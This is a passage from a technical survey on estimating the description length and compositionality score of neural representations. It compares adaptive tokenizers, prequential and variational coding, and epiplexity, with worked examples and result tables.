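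A search can end too early if it stops at the first symbol that adds more to the description's length than it saves. If two symbols only have a meaning together, the first may save almost nothing on its own even though the pair saves a lot. A careful search would therefore also try adding two or three symbols at once.

A fixed-length code can also imitate a variable-length one by filling the unused positions with a blank symbol. A prior that predicts each symbol in the sentence from the earlier ones soon learns that only blanks follow a blank, so all blanks after the first take almost no bits. The description length depends on the number of bits, −log₂ p_w(w), and the number of symbols matters only if it changes the number of bits. Most of the systems below have no prior and count the same number of bits for every symbol.

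### Merging frequent pairs

One family of methods starts from a fixed-length code and shortens it afterwards. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary of a language model, replaces the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols with a new symbol, and then repeats this with the new sequences. Suppose a quantizer with four codebook entries has described four vectors by six symbols each. The pair ab occurs six times, so it becomes X. Then Xc is the most frequent pair, with four occurrences, and becomes Y:

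| Step | Sentences | Symbols | Bits for sentences | Bits for merges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | abcabd, cabcda, abcbab, ddabcc | 24 | 48.0 | 0 | 48.0 |
| X = ab | XcXd, cXcda, XcbX, ddXcc | 18 | 41.8 | 4.0 | 45.8 |
| Y = Xc | YXd, cYda, YbX, ddYc | 14 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 44.8 |

The sentence bits are calculated as if all symbols in the current vocabulary were equally likely, and each merge is specified by two existing symbols. Every sentence expands to six of the original symbols, so the program needs no end markers. After the second merge, no pair occurs more than once. A third merge would remove one symbol but raise the total to 50.3 bits, so merging should stop at two.

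Implementations of byte-pair encoding usually stop at a vocabulary size chosen in advance, without counting the bits needed to describe the merges. *Optimal alphabet for single text compression* (2022) counts the code table for the vocabulary as well as the encoded text, and uses their combined length as an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding the best merges is computationally hard, even to approximate on strings with only two distinct characters, according to *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings and Strongly NP-Hard* (2026).

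Merging doesn't change the predicted vectors, because the decoder can expand every merged symbol. The correction bits therefore stay the same, and any saving has to come from the sentences. A good prior could achieve much of this saving without merging. In the example, every a is followed by b unless it ends the sentence, so the b would take almost no bits under a prior that had learned this. Merging is more useful for identifying larger parts, such as abc, than for shortening a description that already has a good prior. It also makes the score ambiguous, because the merge rules add to A if they belong to the language and to B if they belong to the semantics.

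*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes FAST, a tokenizer for robot movements that works this way. FAST converts a short sequence of movements into frequencies, much as audio compression does, and then merges the resulting symbols by byte-pair encoding. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it used 44 symbols on average, compared with 224 when every number had its own symbol. However, a network that generates new sequences may produce one that expands to the wrong number of frequencies, which the robot can't execute. This problem matters less for measuring description length, where every sentence comes from a real vector, although a prior still wastes some probability on the invalid sequences.

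For activations, the order of the symbols is a bigger problem. Byte-pair encoding merges only adjacent symbols, which makes sense for text and speech. But the units in a layer have no natural order, so a product quantizer may put two symbols that always occur together at opposite ends of the sequence.

### A penalty for each segment

Speech researchers often begin with one vector for every few hundredths of a second. A vowel lasts for several of these frames, so a separate symbol for each frame would repeat itself. An alternative is to divide the recording into segments, give each segment one codebook entry, and minimize

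$$\sum_t \lVert x_t - c_{k(t)}\rVert^2 + \lambda S,$$

where x_t is the vector of frame t, c_{k(t)} is the entry for its segment, S is the number of segments and λ is the penalty for each.

Suppose that each frame is a single number, the six frames are 1.0, 1.6, 0.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.0, and the codebook entries are 1, 2 and 3:

| Entries | Segments | Squared error | Total with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
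| 1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 0.22 | 2.22 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 5.22 | 5.72 |

Choosing the nearest entry for every frame gives the smallest error, but it puts the second frame in its own segment. With the penalty, two segments are best for any λ between 0.1 and 4.8.

For a given codebook and λ, dynamic programming always finds the best division without trying them all. The best division of the first t frames consists of a last segment and the best division of the frames before it. A computer can therefore work through the recording from left to right, comparing at each frame only the possible starting points and codebook entries for the last segment.

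Measuring the description in bits determines the penalty λ. If a segment takes b bits and the errors have standard deviation σ, the formula for correction bits gives λ = 2σ²b ln 2. In the example, naming one of three entries takes 1.6 bits and giving a duration of one to six frames takes 2.6, so b is about 4.2. With σ = 0.3, λ should be about 0.52. If a researcher instead tunes λ until the segments match known phonemes, they are using outside information about the parts, which the definition of C(Z) is meant to avoid.

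A language model's activations also have an order in time, because they follow the successive words of a text, so the method could divide them into segments. But one symbol would then cover several rows of Z, whereas the four-part program describes each row with its own sentence.

### Ordered sentences that can stop early

A second family of methods trains the encoder to produce symbol sequences of different lengths. Liu and colleagues' Ordered Action Tokenization (OAT) describes 32 consecutive robot movements with at most eight symbols, each with 1,000 possible values on a fixed grid. During training, a technique called nested dropout keeps a random number of symbols from the start of the sequence and masks the rest, and the decoder must reconstruct the movements from what remains. Because the first symbol is always kept and the last one rarely is, the encoder learns to put the rough course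 of the movement first and the details later.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to control a robot by predicting the symbols, and measured how often the robot completed its task in four sets of simulations. The baselines were a separate symbol for every number, FAST, a learned tokenizer without ordering called QueST, and a diffusion model that produces movements without symbols. The table gives the success rates in percent:

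| Method | LIBERO | RoboMimic | MetaWorld | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol per number | 14.4 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 27.7 |
| FAST | 23.0 | 24.0 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| QueST, 8 symbols | 48.2 | 66.9 | 17.9 | 52.3 |
| Diffusion model | 36.6 | 67.1 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| OAT, first 2 symbols | 39.8 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| OAT, first 4 symbols | 46.4 | 65.3 | 19.5 | 51.7 |
| OAT, all 8 symbols | 56.3 | 73.1 | 24.4 | 54.6 |
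| OAT without nested dropout | 35.2 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 48.5 |

The ordering clearly helps the network that predicts the symbols. A finer grid did not always help. Raising the number of values per symbol from 1,000 to 4,375 lowered the success rate on LIBERO from 56.3% to 46.9%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the symbols being harder to predict. Less predictable symbols would also make the description longer. But success rates don't measure description length, and robots often failed with FAST and with one symbol per number even though both methods reconstructed the movements accurately.

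OAT has no rule for choosing the length of a sentence, so the user picks one length for all inputs. Liu and colleagues call this suboptimal and leave a better choice to future work. The marginal rule could choose a length for each input, since the decoder accepts the first one, two or more symbols of any sentence. One would reconstruct the movements from each of the eight possible beginnings and keep the beginning with the fewest bits in total.

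A stop symbol lets the encoder end the sentence itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, train a language model to translate a text into a shorter sequence of new symbols, ending with a stop symbol, and then back into text. In their analysis, a passage with information content H has an error of He^(−βK) after K symbols. If another symbol has a price λ, the best length is

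$$K = \frac{\ln(\beta H) - \ln \lambda}{\beta}.$$

This is the marginal rule for lengths that can vary continuously. If each symbol halves the error, a passage with twice the information should get one more symbol.

Li and colleagues' training loss follows this rule less closely. It penalizes the squared difference between the achieved compression ratio and a target. If the target is 100 symbols for a text of 1,000 words or word pieces, a sentence of 50 symbols gets the same penalty as one of 150. The penalty therefore encourages longer sentences than simple texts need.

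### Lengths from the total error

Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *INFOTOK*, derive the length of a sentence from how improbable the input is. Suppose four videos have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the vocabulary consists of 0 and 1. A fixed-length code needs two symbols per video, while a code with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 needs 1.75 on average, the minimum. Some earlier tokenizers trained with randomly chosen lengths and then searched for the shortest adequate length. *INFOTOK* proves that this approach can use arbitrarily many times more symbols than the optimum, because the training loss does not favor short sentences for common videos.

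The exact probability of a real video is unknown, so their system, InfoTok, estimates it from the reconstruction error of an existing fixed-length tokenizer. It works in four steps:

1. The existing tokenizer, Cosmos, encodes the video and decodes it again.
2. InfoTok sets the length in proportion to the error, so that a video with twice the average error gets twice the average number of symbols. The user chooses the average.
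3. A Transformer moves information out of the positions with the smallest errors, and InfoTok drops these positions.
4. A list with one bit per position records which ones remain.

Ye and colleagues tested InfoTok on two video collections, TokenBench and DAVIS. These are the results for TokenBench, where a higher PSNR means smaller pixel errors and a lower FVD means more realistic videos:

| Tokenizer | Bits per 16 pixels | PSNR | FVD |
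|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, fixed length | 1.00 | 30.01 | 49 |
| InfoTok | 0.81 | 30.08 | 49 |
| ElasticTok, variable length | 0.81 | 28.26 | 141 |
| InfoTok | 0.56 | 29.27 | 70 |
| ElasticTok, variable length | 0.56 | 27.34 | 194 |

InfoTok thus matched Cosmos with about 20% fewer bits, as Ye and colleagues claim in the abstract. In the introduction, they claim a saving of about 50% without loss of quality, but at 0.56 bits the quality was visibly lower than with Cosmos. On DAVIS, InfoTok was slightly worse than Cosmos even at 0.81 bits. InfoTok's estimated lengths were good. When Ye and colleagues tried several lengths for every video and chose the best combination for the whole collection, the PSNR on TokenBench at 0.56 bits rose only from 29.30 to 29.39. This test used a version of InfoTok trained for several average lengths at once.

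The rule is less suitable for finding the parts of a representation. Its theory assumes that the symbols alone reproduce the video exactly, so the sentences must encode all the noise. In a description with correction bits, the noise belongs in the corrections. InfoTok would give a noisy vector a long sentence because its error is large, even if more symbols barely reduced that error.

### The fewest symbols that meet an error limit

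Duggal, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Adaptive Image Tokenization for Minimum Program Search*, describe their tokenizer, KARL, as a search for short programs. The symbols are the program and the decoder is the machine that runs it. For an image x, an error limit ε and at most T symbols, they define the approximate complexity as

$$\min\{\,t \le T : \text{error}(x, \hat{x}_t) \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

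where $\hat{x}_t$ is the image reconstructed from t symbols. Checking every t would be slow, so they train the encoder to predict the answer. In each training step, the encoder first describes an image as well as it can with a random number of symbols, and the system records the error. The encoder then receives the same image, this error as its target and a larger number of symbols, and learns to mark the additional ones as unnecessary.

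The comparison used photographs from ImageNet and two other adaptive tokenizers. One-D-Piece trains with ordered symbols, and ALIT, which Duggal, Isola and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Length Image Tokenization via Recurrent Allocation*, had introduced earlier, adds symbols in rounds until the error is small enough. Each could use up to 256 symbols:

| Tokenizer | Average symbols, error limit 0.05 | Average symbols, error limit 0.09 | Encoder and decoder runs, error limit 0.09 |
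|---|---|---|---|
| One-D-Piece | 248 | 178 | 6.6 |
| ALIT | 221 | 129 | 8.0 |
| KARL | 225 | 146 | 2 |

KARL is much faster, but at the looser limit it needs 13% more symbols than ALIT, so it doesn't find the shortest programs even among existing tokenizers. Duggal and colleagues acknowledge that systems of this kind can't guarantee minimal length. Their example is an image of the Mandelbrot set, which a few lines of code can draw but KARL uses about 98 symbols to represent. A chessboard gets all 256 symbols because it doesn't resemble the photographs in the training data, so the length also measures how familiar an image is. Pure noise also gets 256, but unlike the chessboard, it has high Kolmogorov complexity.

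Unlike the marginal rule, an error limit doesn't depend on how much each added symbol reduces the error. Going from 32 to 256 symbols barely reduced the error for noise but reduced it a lot for the chessboard. The marginal rule would therefore give the noise a short sentence and leave the rest to the corrections. Duggal and colleagues suggest that this rate of improvement could help tell structure from noise, but KARL doesn't use it to set the length.

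They also criticize ordered codes such as One-D-Piece, because the best short description of an image need not be the beginning of the best long one. The earlier residual quantization example has the same problem, since the best first entry for the number 5 was 6 on its own but 0 if a second entry followed.

### Measuring what the next symbols add

*Structure over Pixels* (Wyrwiński, Dobek and Krawiec, 2026) applies STROP, the system closest to a search for parts in a network's activations, to DINOv3, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. An encoder turns the activations for one image into at most 64 ordered symbols from a vocabulary of 1,024, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from the first L symbols.

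STROP starts with a length proportional to the error, as InfoTok does. Wyrwiński and colleagues note that this confuses difficulty with the need for more symbols, since a hard image has a large error at any length. So they also measure the error with two fewer symbols and two more, and use the results to multiply the length by a factor between 0.4 and 1.3. If both changes affect the error by 3%, the formula reduces the length to about 54% of the first estimate. If both affect it by 30%, the length grows by about 19%. A small network then learns to predict the corrected length from the activations.

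To test how much information the sentences preserve, they trained a classifier to label every region of an image from the reconstructed activations. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent, on two image collections:

| Tokenizer | Bits per image | PASCAL VOC | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, 25 symbols | 250 | 66.3 | 25.0 |
| Fixed length, 32 symbols | 320 | 67.0 | 25.8 |
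| STROP, variable length | about 250 | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Fixed length, 64 symbols | 640 | 73.0 | 32.3 |
| Original activations | | 80.3 | 42.1 |

STROP's bit count includes 6 bits per image to encode the length. With the same number of bits, variable-length codes beat fixed-length ones when both consist of ordered symbols. But a fixed five-by-five grid, with one symbol per position, did about as well as STROP with the same 250 bits. Variable length may therefore only have made up for a disadvantage of the ordered layout.

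On CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, sentence length correlated with the number of objects at about 0.74. For real photographs, the relationship between length and scene complexity was weaker. The correlation is encouraging, but a sentence can have the right length even if its symbols don't represent the right objects.

### The bits these objectives leave out

Compared with the four terms of the description length, the objectives account for the sentences and the corrections in different ways:

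| Method | Sentences | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair merging | Number of symbols | Unchanged by merging |
| Segment penalty | λ for each segment | Squared error |
| OAT | Not counted | Squared error |
| Li and colleagues | Distance from a target ratio | Errors in the reconstructed text |
| InfoTok | Average length set in advance | Reconstruction error |
| KARL | Number of symbols | Upper limit on the error |
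| STROP | Number of symbols | Change in error from nearby lengths |

None of them counts the bits for the language or the semantics, and the largest omission is usually the decoder. Duggal and colleagues treat the decoder as a constant because all images share it, which is reasonable for comparing the complexity of two images. But computing C(Z) requires the full length of the semantics, which is part of B.

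By a rough calculation, the omitted decoder can take more bits than the sentences it decodes. The small version of STROP has 13.5 million trainable weights. If half of them belong to the decoder and each takes 16 bits, the decoder takes 108 million bits. The sentences for all of the roughly 118,000 training images in COCO, one of the collections used to train STROP, take only about 30 million bits, at 250 bits each. The weights can probably be compressed, but a decoder of this size can't be ignored. These objectives also reward a decoder for memorizing its training data, as the loss of the discrete autoencoder does.

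### What carries over to network activations

The marginal rule applies to any vectors, and nested dropout needs only an encoder, a decoder and a measure of error. STROP shows that such a system can be trained on the activations of a fixed image network. The other systems encode images, video, text or movements, and none of them appears to have been tested on the hidden activations of a language model.

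Even STROP stops adding symbols far too early to describe its activations fully. The small DINOv3 network produces 384 numbers at each of 256 positions, or 98,304 per image. By the formula at the start of this section, a 10-bit symbol is worth adding if it lowers the squared error by 0.014%, but STROP shortens its sentences when two symbols change the error by 3%. With 250 bits for the sentence and only one correction bit per number, C would be about 1.003, even without counting the decoder. A search for C(Z) would need a limit much higher than 64 symbols and a rule that compares the bits each symbol adds with the correction bits it saves.

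It is also unclear whether the symbols would be reusable parts. Duggal and colleagues report signs that the symbols in ALIT specialize, which might help to discover objects. Removing one symbol from a STROP sentence mostly changes one region of the image. But Li and colleagues found that the same symbol can stand for different things in different contexts. Describing these context-dependent meanings takes more bits, which a count of symbols doesn't include. The objects in the CLEVR scenes are known, but a correlation between their number and the length of the sentence can't show whether five symbols describe five objects or divide two objects into five pieces.

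## Measuring how complex the language and the semantics are

Once a search has found sentences, computing the score C still requires K(p_w) and K(f), the lengths of the language and the semantics, which the training losses leave out. If both are neural networks, counting their weights grossly overstates these lengths.

A small decoder for the worked example might have 160 inputs (one for each of the ten symbols at each of the 16 positions), 256 hidden units and 64 outputs. Its 57,664 weights take about 1.85 million bits at 32 bits each, while the table that generated the vectors takes 350 bits. Using the decoder's size instead of the table's lowers C from 1.41 to 1.03, close to the score of a decoder that has memorized the vectors.

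Overcounting the language has the opposite effect, since K(p_w) is part of A and K(f) is part of B. The worked example's language takes 7 bits, but a Transformer prior with 100,000 weights would take 3.2 million bits. Counting the weights of both networks would raise C to 2.65, which would mostly reflect the networks' sizes.

### Prequential coding

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, avoided this problem with *prequential coding*, which encodes the data with a network that is still learning from them. Imagine a sender who has the sentences and the vectors, and a receiver who has only the sentences. They agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, and then proceed as follows:

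1. The sender encodes the first vector without a trained model, which takes many bits.
2. Both train a decoder on the first sentence and its vector. Because they use the same seed, they get the same weights.
3. The sender encodes the second vector with this decoder's prediction.
4. Both train a decoder on the first two pairs, the sender encodes the third vector with it, and so on.

If $f_{n-1}$ is the decoder trained on the first n − 1 pairs, the total is

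$$L_{\text{preq}}(Z|W) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 \mathcal{N}\big(z_n;\, f_{n-1}(w_n)\big).$$

At the end, the receiver has all the vectors and can train the final decoder on them, so the total code length covers both the data and the model. The same procedure works for the language if the sender encodes sentences instead of vectors, using −log₂ p_{n−1}(w_n) bits for each. Both cases take only the sentences from the autoencoder and train new decoders and priors from scratch.

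The following learning curve is invented, but it starts and ends at the worked example's costs of about 556 and 130 bits per vector. The decoder trains again only after each chunk of vectors:

| Vectors already sent | Vectors in the next chunk | Bits per vector | Bits for the chunk | Bits with the final decoder | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 556 | 27,800 | 6,500 | 21,300 |
| 50 | 50 | 300 | 15,000 | 6,500 | 8,500 |
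| 100 | 100 | 180 | 18,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 300 | 140 | 42,000 | 39,000 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 131 | 65,500 | 65,000 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 168,300 | 130,000 | 38,300 |

On a graph of bits per vector, the total is the area under the curve. A horizontal line at the curve's final value divides this area in two. The part below the line, 130,000 bits, is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the final decoder. The part above it, 38,300 bits, is the estimate of K(f), which is small when the network learns the rule from a few examples.

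The estimate is still about a hundred times the length of the table, because the network has to learn from examples that the vectors consist of 16 independent pieces. But C only drops from 1.41 to 1.32, since the corrections make up most of B. If the vectors had no noise and the excess were just as large, C would drop from about 154 to 2.4.

### When the area can be split

The split relies on a theorem called the symmetry of information. By this theorem, describing the data and the model together takes as many bits, up to small terms, as describing the model and then the data given the model. Subtracting the bits needed to describe the data given the model from the prequential total should therefore leave the complexity of the model. Elmoznino and colleagues state two conditions for this: the final model must compress the data well, and passing examples to the learner must be an efficient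 way to convey the model.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* why the result is still only a heuristic. The prequential total and the code length of the data are both upper bounds on the true lengths, so subtracting one from the other can give an estimate of K(f) that is too high or too low.

The result also depends on how one measures the final number of bits per vector. Elmoznino and colleagues take it from the lowest point of the learning curve, where the decoder predicts vectors it hasn't seen. Finzi and colleagues encode the training data again with the final model. These methods give opposite answers for a decoder that memorizes. If each sentence is an index, as in the earlier example, the vectors already sent don't help to predict the next one. The curve stays flat at 556 bits per vector, so the first method assigns all 556,000 bits to the corrections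 and none to the semantics. But the final decoder reproduces its training data perfectly, so the second method assigns all the bits to the semantics.

For the score itself, this makes no difference, because A and B are each a complete prequential total:

$$C(Z) \approx 1 + \frac{L_{\text{preq}}(W)}{L_{\text{preq}}(Z|W)}.$$

The memorizing decoder scores 1.02 under either method. The split is needed only to tell whether a low score comes from a complicated rule or from noise.

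### Training in chunks or online

An exact prequential code for 1,000 vectors requires 999 rounds of training, so most researchers add the data in chunks. When Elmoznino and colleagues measured languages that were given in advance, they added 50 points at a time. Large chunks lengthen the code, especially at the beginning, when the network would improve fastest. If the decoder in the table above also trained after the first ten vectors and could then encode the next 40 at 400 bits each, the total would fall by 6,240 bits, about a sixth of the estimate of K(f).

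Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, trained a single network continuously instead. They test the network on each new batch, add its loss to the code length, and then train on that batch. The network also keeps revisiting earlier examples. Several pointers read through the stored data in order and occasionally jump back to the beginning, so the examples don't all have to be held in memory.

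Bornschein and colleagues compared this method with training from scratch on growing chunks, using the same networks and a wide range of computing budgets. The online method gave the shortest codes on four image collections, except on CIFAR-100 at the largest budgets, where training from scratch did better. They suspect this is because a network trained first on part of the data often generalizes worse than one trained on all of it at once.

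They also improved on earlier results for the same or very similar networks. These codes describe the labels of images to a receiver who already has the images, and their lengths include the network:

| Data and network | Earlier code, in chunks | Online code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 4.1 kilobits | 3.0 kilobits |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-type network | 45.3 kilobits | 31.9 kilobits |
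| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.8 megabits | 3.2 megabits |

Part of this improvement comes from training techniques rather than from training online. Adding three techniques to the online method shortened the CIFAR-10 code by 28%, from 46.7 to 33.6 kilobits, and most of the reduction came from standardizing the weights of the convolutional layers. A difference of that size between two representations may therefore come from the training rather than the representations.

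### How the learner affects the result

The architecture, optimizer, initial weights, hyperparameters and any data augmentation are all part of the program that prints the data. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) therefore adds their length to the prequential total and recommends counting it when comparing very different approaches to learning. Choosing the best of 250 settings adds only 8 bits. But if the decoder started with weights already trained on Z, the learning curve would be flat from the start, and the semantics would appear to take no bits. So the initial weights must come from a short program, such as a random number generator with a given seed.

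Early stopping has a similar loophole. In each round of training on the given languages, Elmoznino and colleagues used 400 separate data points to decide when to stop. A receiver doesn't have these points, so a strict code would have to include them or base the decision on data already sent. When training on chunks, Bornschein and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data already sent to calibrate the network's confidence, which a receiver could do too.

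Large networks can also overfit the first few examples and make very confident mistakes. In Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 experiment, a VGG-type network encoded new labels in fewer bits than guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length was worse than guessing until 5,000. A representation with only 1,000 rows might therefore look complex just because there were too few rows for later savings in bits to offset the long codes for the early ones. Blier and Ollivier shortened the codes by switching between models as the data accumulated, even when these were copies of one network trained for different lengths of time.

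The order of the data can matter to a network trained by gradient descent, though it would not matter to an ideal Bayesian learner, whose probabilities for the successive points multiply to the same product in any order. If all the sentences with a rare symbol come last, for example, the decoder has to learn that symbol's meaning at the end, which raises the loss when the curve should already be flat. Shuffling the rows and averaging over several orders reduces this problem. For the language, the order of symbols within a sentence matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers on records of chess games and found that placing the final position before the moves made the games harder to predict but gave the model more structure to learn.

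Despite this dependence, the learning curve contains information that the final accuracy doesn't. Bornschein and colleagues superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw all three colors predicted about as well as a network that saw only red. But the red-only network had a code about 430 bits shorter, because the others needed more examples to learn which colors to ignore. A decoder that has to learn to ignore useless symbols should have a longer code for the same reason.

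### Simple rules that a network can't learn

A short program can be very hard to learn from examples. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step and each new cell depends only on the old cell and its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss was large, although the program for rule 54 is as short as the others.

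Semantics of this kind make B too large. If the network learns the rule slowly, the excess goes into the estimate of K(f), and if it learns nothing, the excess goes into the corrections. C is too low in both cases.

Suppose each 16-symbol sentence in the worked example seeds a pseudorandom number generator that produces all 64 numbers of the vector. If the generator takes 2,000 bits to describe, C should be about 28. A network would find no pattern and would still use 556 bits per vector, giving a score of 1.10.

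It isn't obvious that 28 is the better answer. Changing one symbol in such a sentence changes the whole vector unpredictably, so the symbols have no meanings that carry over to other sentences. To anyone who can't run the generator backwards or guess its program, this representation looks like the table of random clusters that the definition is supposed to score low. It scores high because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't limit the computation needed to find or run a program. A learner that fails here may therefore estimate C(Z) incorrectly, yet give an answer that better matches the intuition behind the definition.

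### Encoding the weights directly

Another way to measure a network is to compress its weights. Common methods remove unimportant weights or store weights with fewer digits. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best methods for large language models need 4 bits or fewer per weight, with little loss of performance. At 4 bits per weight, the small decoder above would take about 231,000 bits, for a score of 1.15. But the compressed length still grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. Qiu and colleagues point out that a network with billions of weights must be highly compressible if it was trained on only a few examples, and that these methods can't fully exploit this.

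A *variational code* gives each weight only as much precision as it needs. It replaces the single value of a weight by a probability distribution, and the length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{data})\big].$$

Here α is the distribution of the weights before training and β the distribution after it. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to get from α to β. If a weight starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and ends with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If the weight's distribution hasn't changed, the divergence is zero. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses this term to measure the complexity of small classifiers that test what a network's activations contain.

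Unlike prequential coding, a variational code has a separate term for the model. It can also show when a network has learned nothing general. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST digits with random labels, which ordinary training can memorize. With the variational objective, the code became as long as a plain list of the labels, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the code was shorter than the list, and about half of it described the weights.

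Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on the labels of two image collections:

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | CIFAR-10, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two weight-based lengths are lower bounds because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network. Each code also used a different network, so the table compares the best available results rather than several measurements of one model. The variational code favored small networks, and its best network for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70% of the test images correctly, compared with 93% for the prequential code.

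Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain the poor variational results. They suspected imperfect optimization, or distributions too simple to describe what the network had learned, and doubted that the choice of α was the cause. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that an asymptotically optimal family of variational codes exists for Transformer encoders. There may thus be better variational codes than the ones Blier and Ollivier tried, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

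### Structure for a learner with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues build the limit on computation into the definition. They consider only programs P that can generate data and calculate their probabilities within T steps, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big].$$

The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data X, and the second term is the *time-bounded entropy* of X. If two programs tie, the shorter one is used, so the division between the terms is fixed, unlike the division between A and B in the definition of C. In the conditional version, applied to vectors given their sentences, epiplexity corresponds to K(f) and time-bounded entropy to the correction bits.

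Finzi and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no structure and nearly maximum entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time. This matches what a network would find in the generator example.

To estimate epiplexity, researchers train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and keep the one with the shortest total description for a given computing budget. They measure the network's description length either by the area between the loss curve and the final loss or by requential coding, a newer method that Qiu and colleagues describe in detail. In requential coding, a student network generates candidate training examples, and a teacher network, usually trained on real data, selects among them. The receiver can run the same student, so the sender only has to specify which candidates to use.

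The number of bits needed per example is roughly the divergence between teacher and student. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.8, encoding a particular toss drawn from the teacher with the student's probabilities takes 0.52 bits on average. Conveying *some* toss with the teacher's distribution takes only about 0.05 bits, plus an overhead for each message. This overhead is negligible for large batches, but in something as small as the worked example, 100 messages could add about 500 bits, more than the whole table.

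Qiu and colleagues report that requential codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential codes, which also have to encode the training data. Finzi and colleagues found that the area above the final loss alone was typically several times larger than the requential code. The two estimates correlated well across their datasets, although they warn that this isn't guaranteed. Requential coding usually took two to ten times as long. It also gives the length of the student rather than the original network, so in a calculation of C, the student would have to predict the vectors too.

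Replacing the four terms of C with their time-bounded versions would make the score depend on the computing budget. Finzi and colleagues expect larger budgets generally to raise epiplexity and lower time-bounded entropy, as models find patterns in what previously looked like noise. Two researchers with the same table of activations could therefore get different parts and different scores unless they first agreed on a budget.

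## How errors in the search change the compositionality score

Even if researchers agree on a computing budget and on how to measure every term, the search may give them a program that isn't the shortest. Their score will then be too high or too low, depending on where the program uses more bits than necessary. The figures below follow from Elmoznino and colleagues' formulas and the assumptions stated with each example. They are not published results.

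### Why a bound on the total does not bound the score

A search can only overestimate the total length, apart from estimation errors such as leaving out the bits for the training procedure. But the score can be too high or too low, because it depends on how the total divides between A and B.

Suppose the program found by the search has A + a bits for language and sentences and B + b bits for semantics and corrections. The sum a + b can't be negative, but either number can be. The measured score is

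$$C' = 1 + \frac{A+a}{B+b},$$

which is too high exactly when a/A is greater than b/B. Wasted sentence bits therefore raise the score, and wasted semantics or correction bits lower it.

If a search for the worked example returns a total that is 10% too long, the excess is 18,300 bits. The score rises from 1.41 to 1.55 if all the excess is in the sentences, and falls to 1.36 if it is all in the corrections.

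High scores are especially sensitive to errors in B. Without noise, the example has a B of 350 bits and a score of 154. Adding 100 bits to the semantics would lower the score to 120, while adding them to the sentences instead would raise it by only 0.3.

### Four wrong programs for the worked example

Each program below prints the same noisy table of 1,000 vectors. Like the paper's formulas, the counts leave out the few bits needed to state a simple rule, such as "write the pieces side by side".

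| Program | A | B | Total | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating program | 53,200 | 129,800 | 183,000 | 1.41 |
| One code per vector | 10,000 | 556,200 | 566,200 | 1.02 |
| Every word twice | 106,300 | 129,800 | 236,200 | 1.82 |
| Five words instead of ten | 37,200 | 524,400 | 561,500 | 1.07 |
| Noise written as symbols | 182,700 | 350 | 183,000 | about 525 |

The program with one code per vector is the memorizing decoder from earlier. It needs no corrections, but B is more than four times as large as it should be.

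A cleverer version of this program is much harder to rule out by length. The semantics could contain the generating program, use it to print Z, and return the row whose number is in the sentence. B would then be about 183,000 bits and A about 10,000. The total would be only 5% longer than the generating program, but C would be 1.05. The score can therefore be close to 1 even when the total is nearly optimal, although gradient descent is unlikely to find such a decoder.

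The program that writes every word twice has sentences of 32 symbols, and its semantics uses only one symbol from each pair. If the language is memoryless, meaning that each symbol is encoded independently of the others, every copy takes another 3.32 bits although it adds no information. The sentences then take twice as many bits, and C rises to 1.82.

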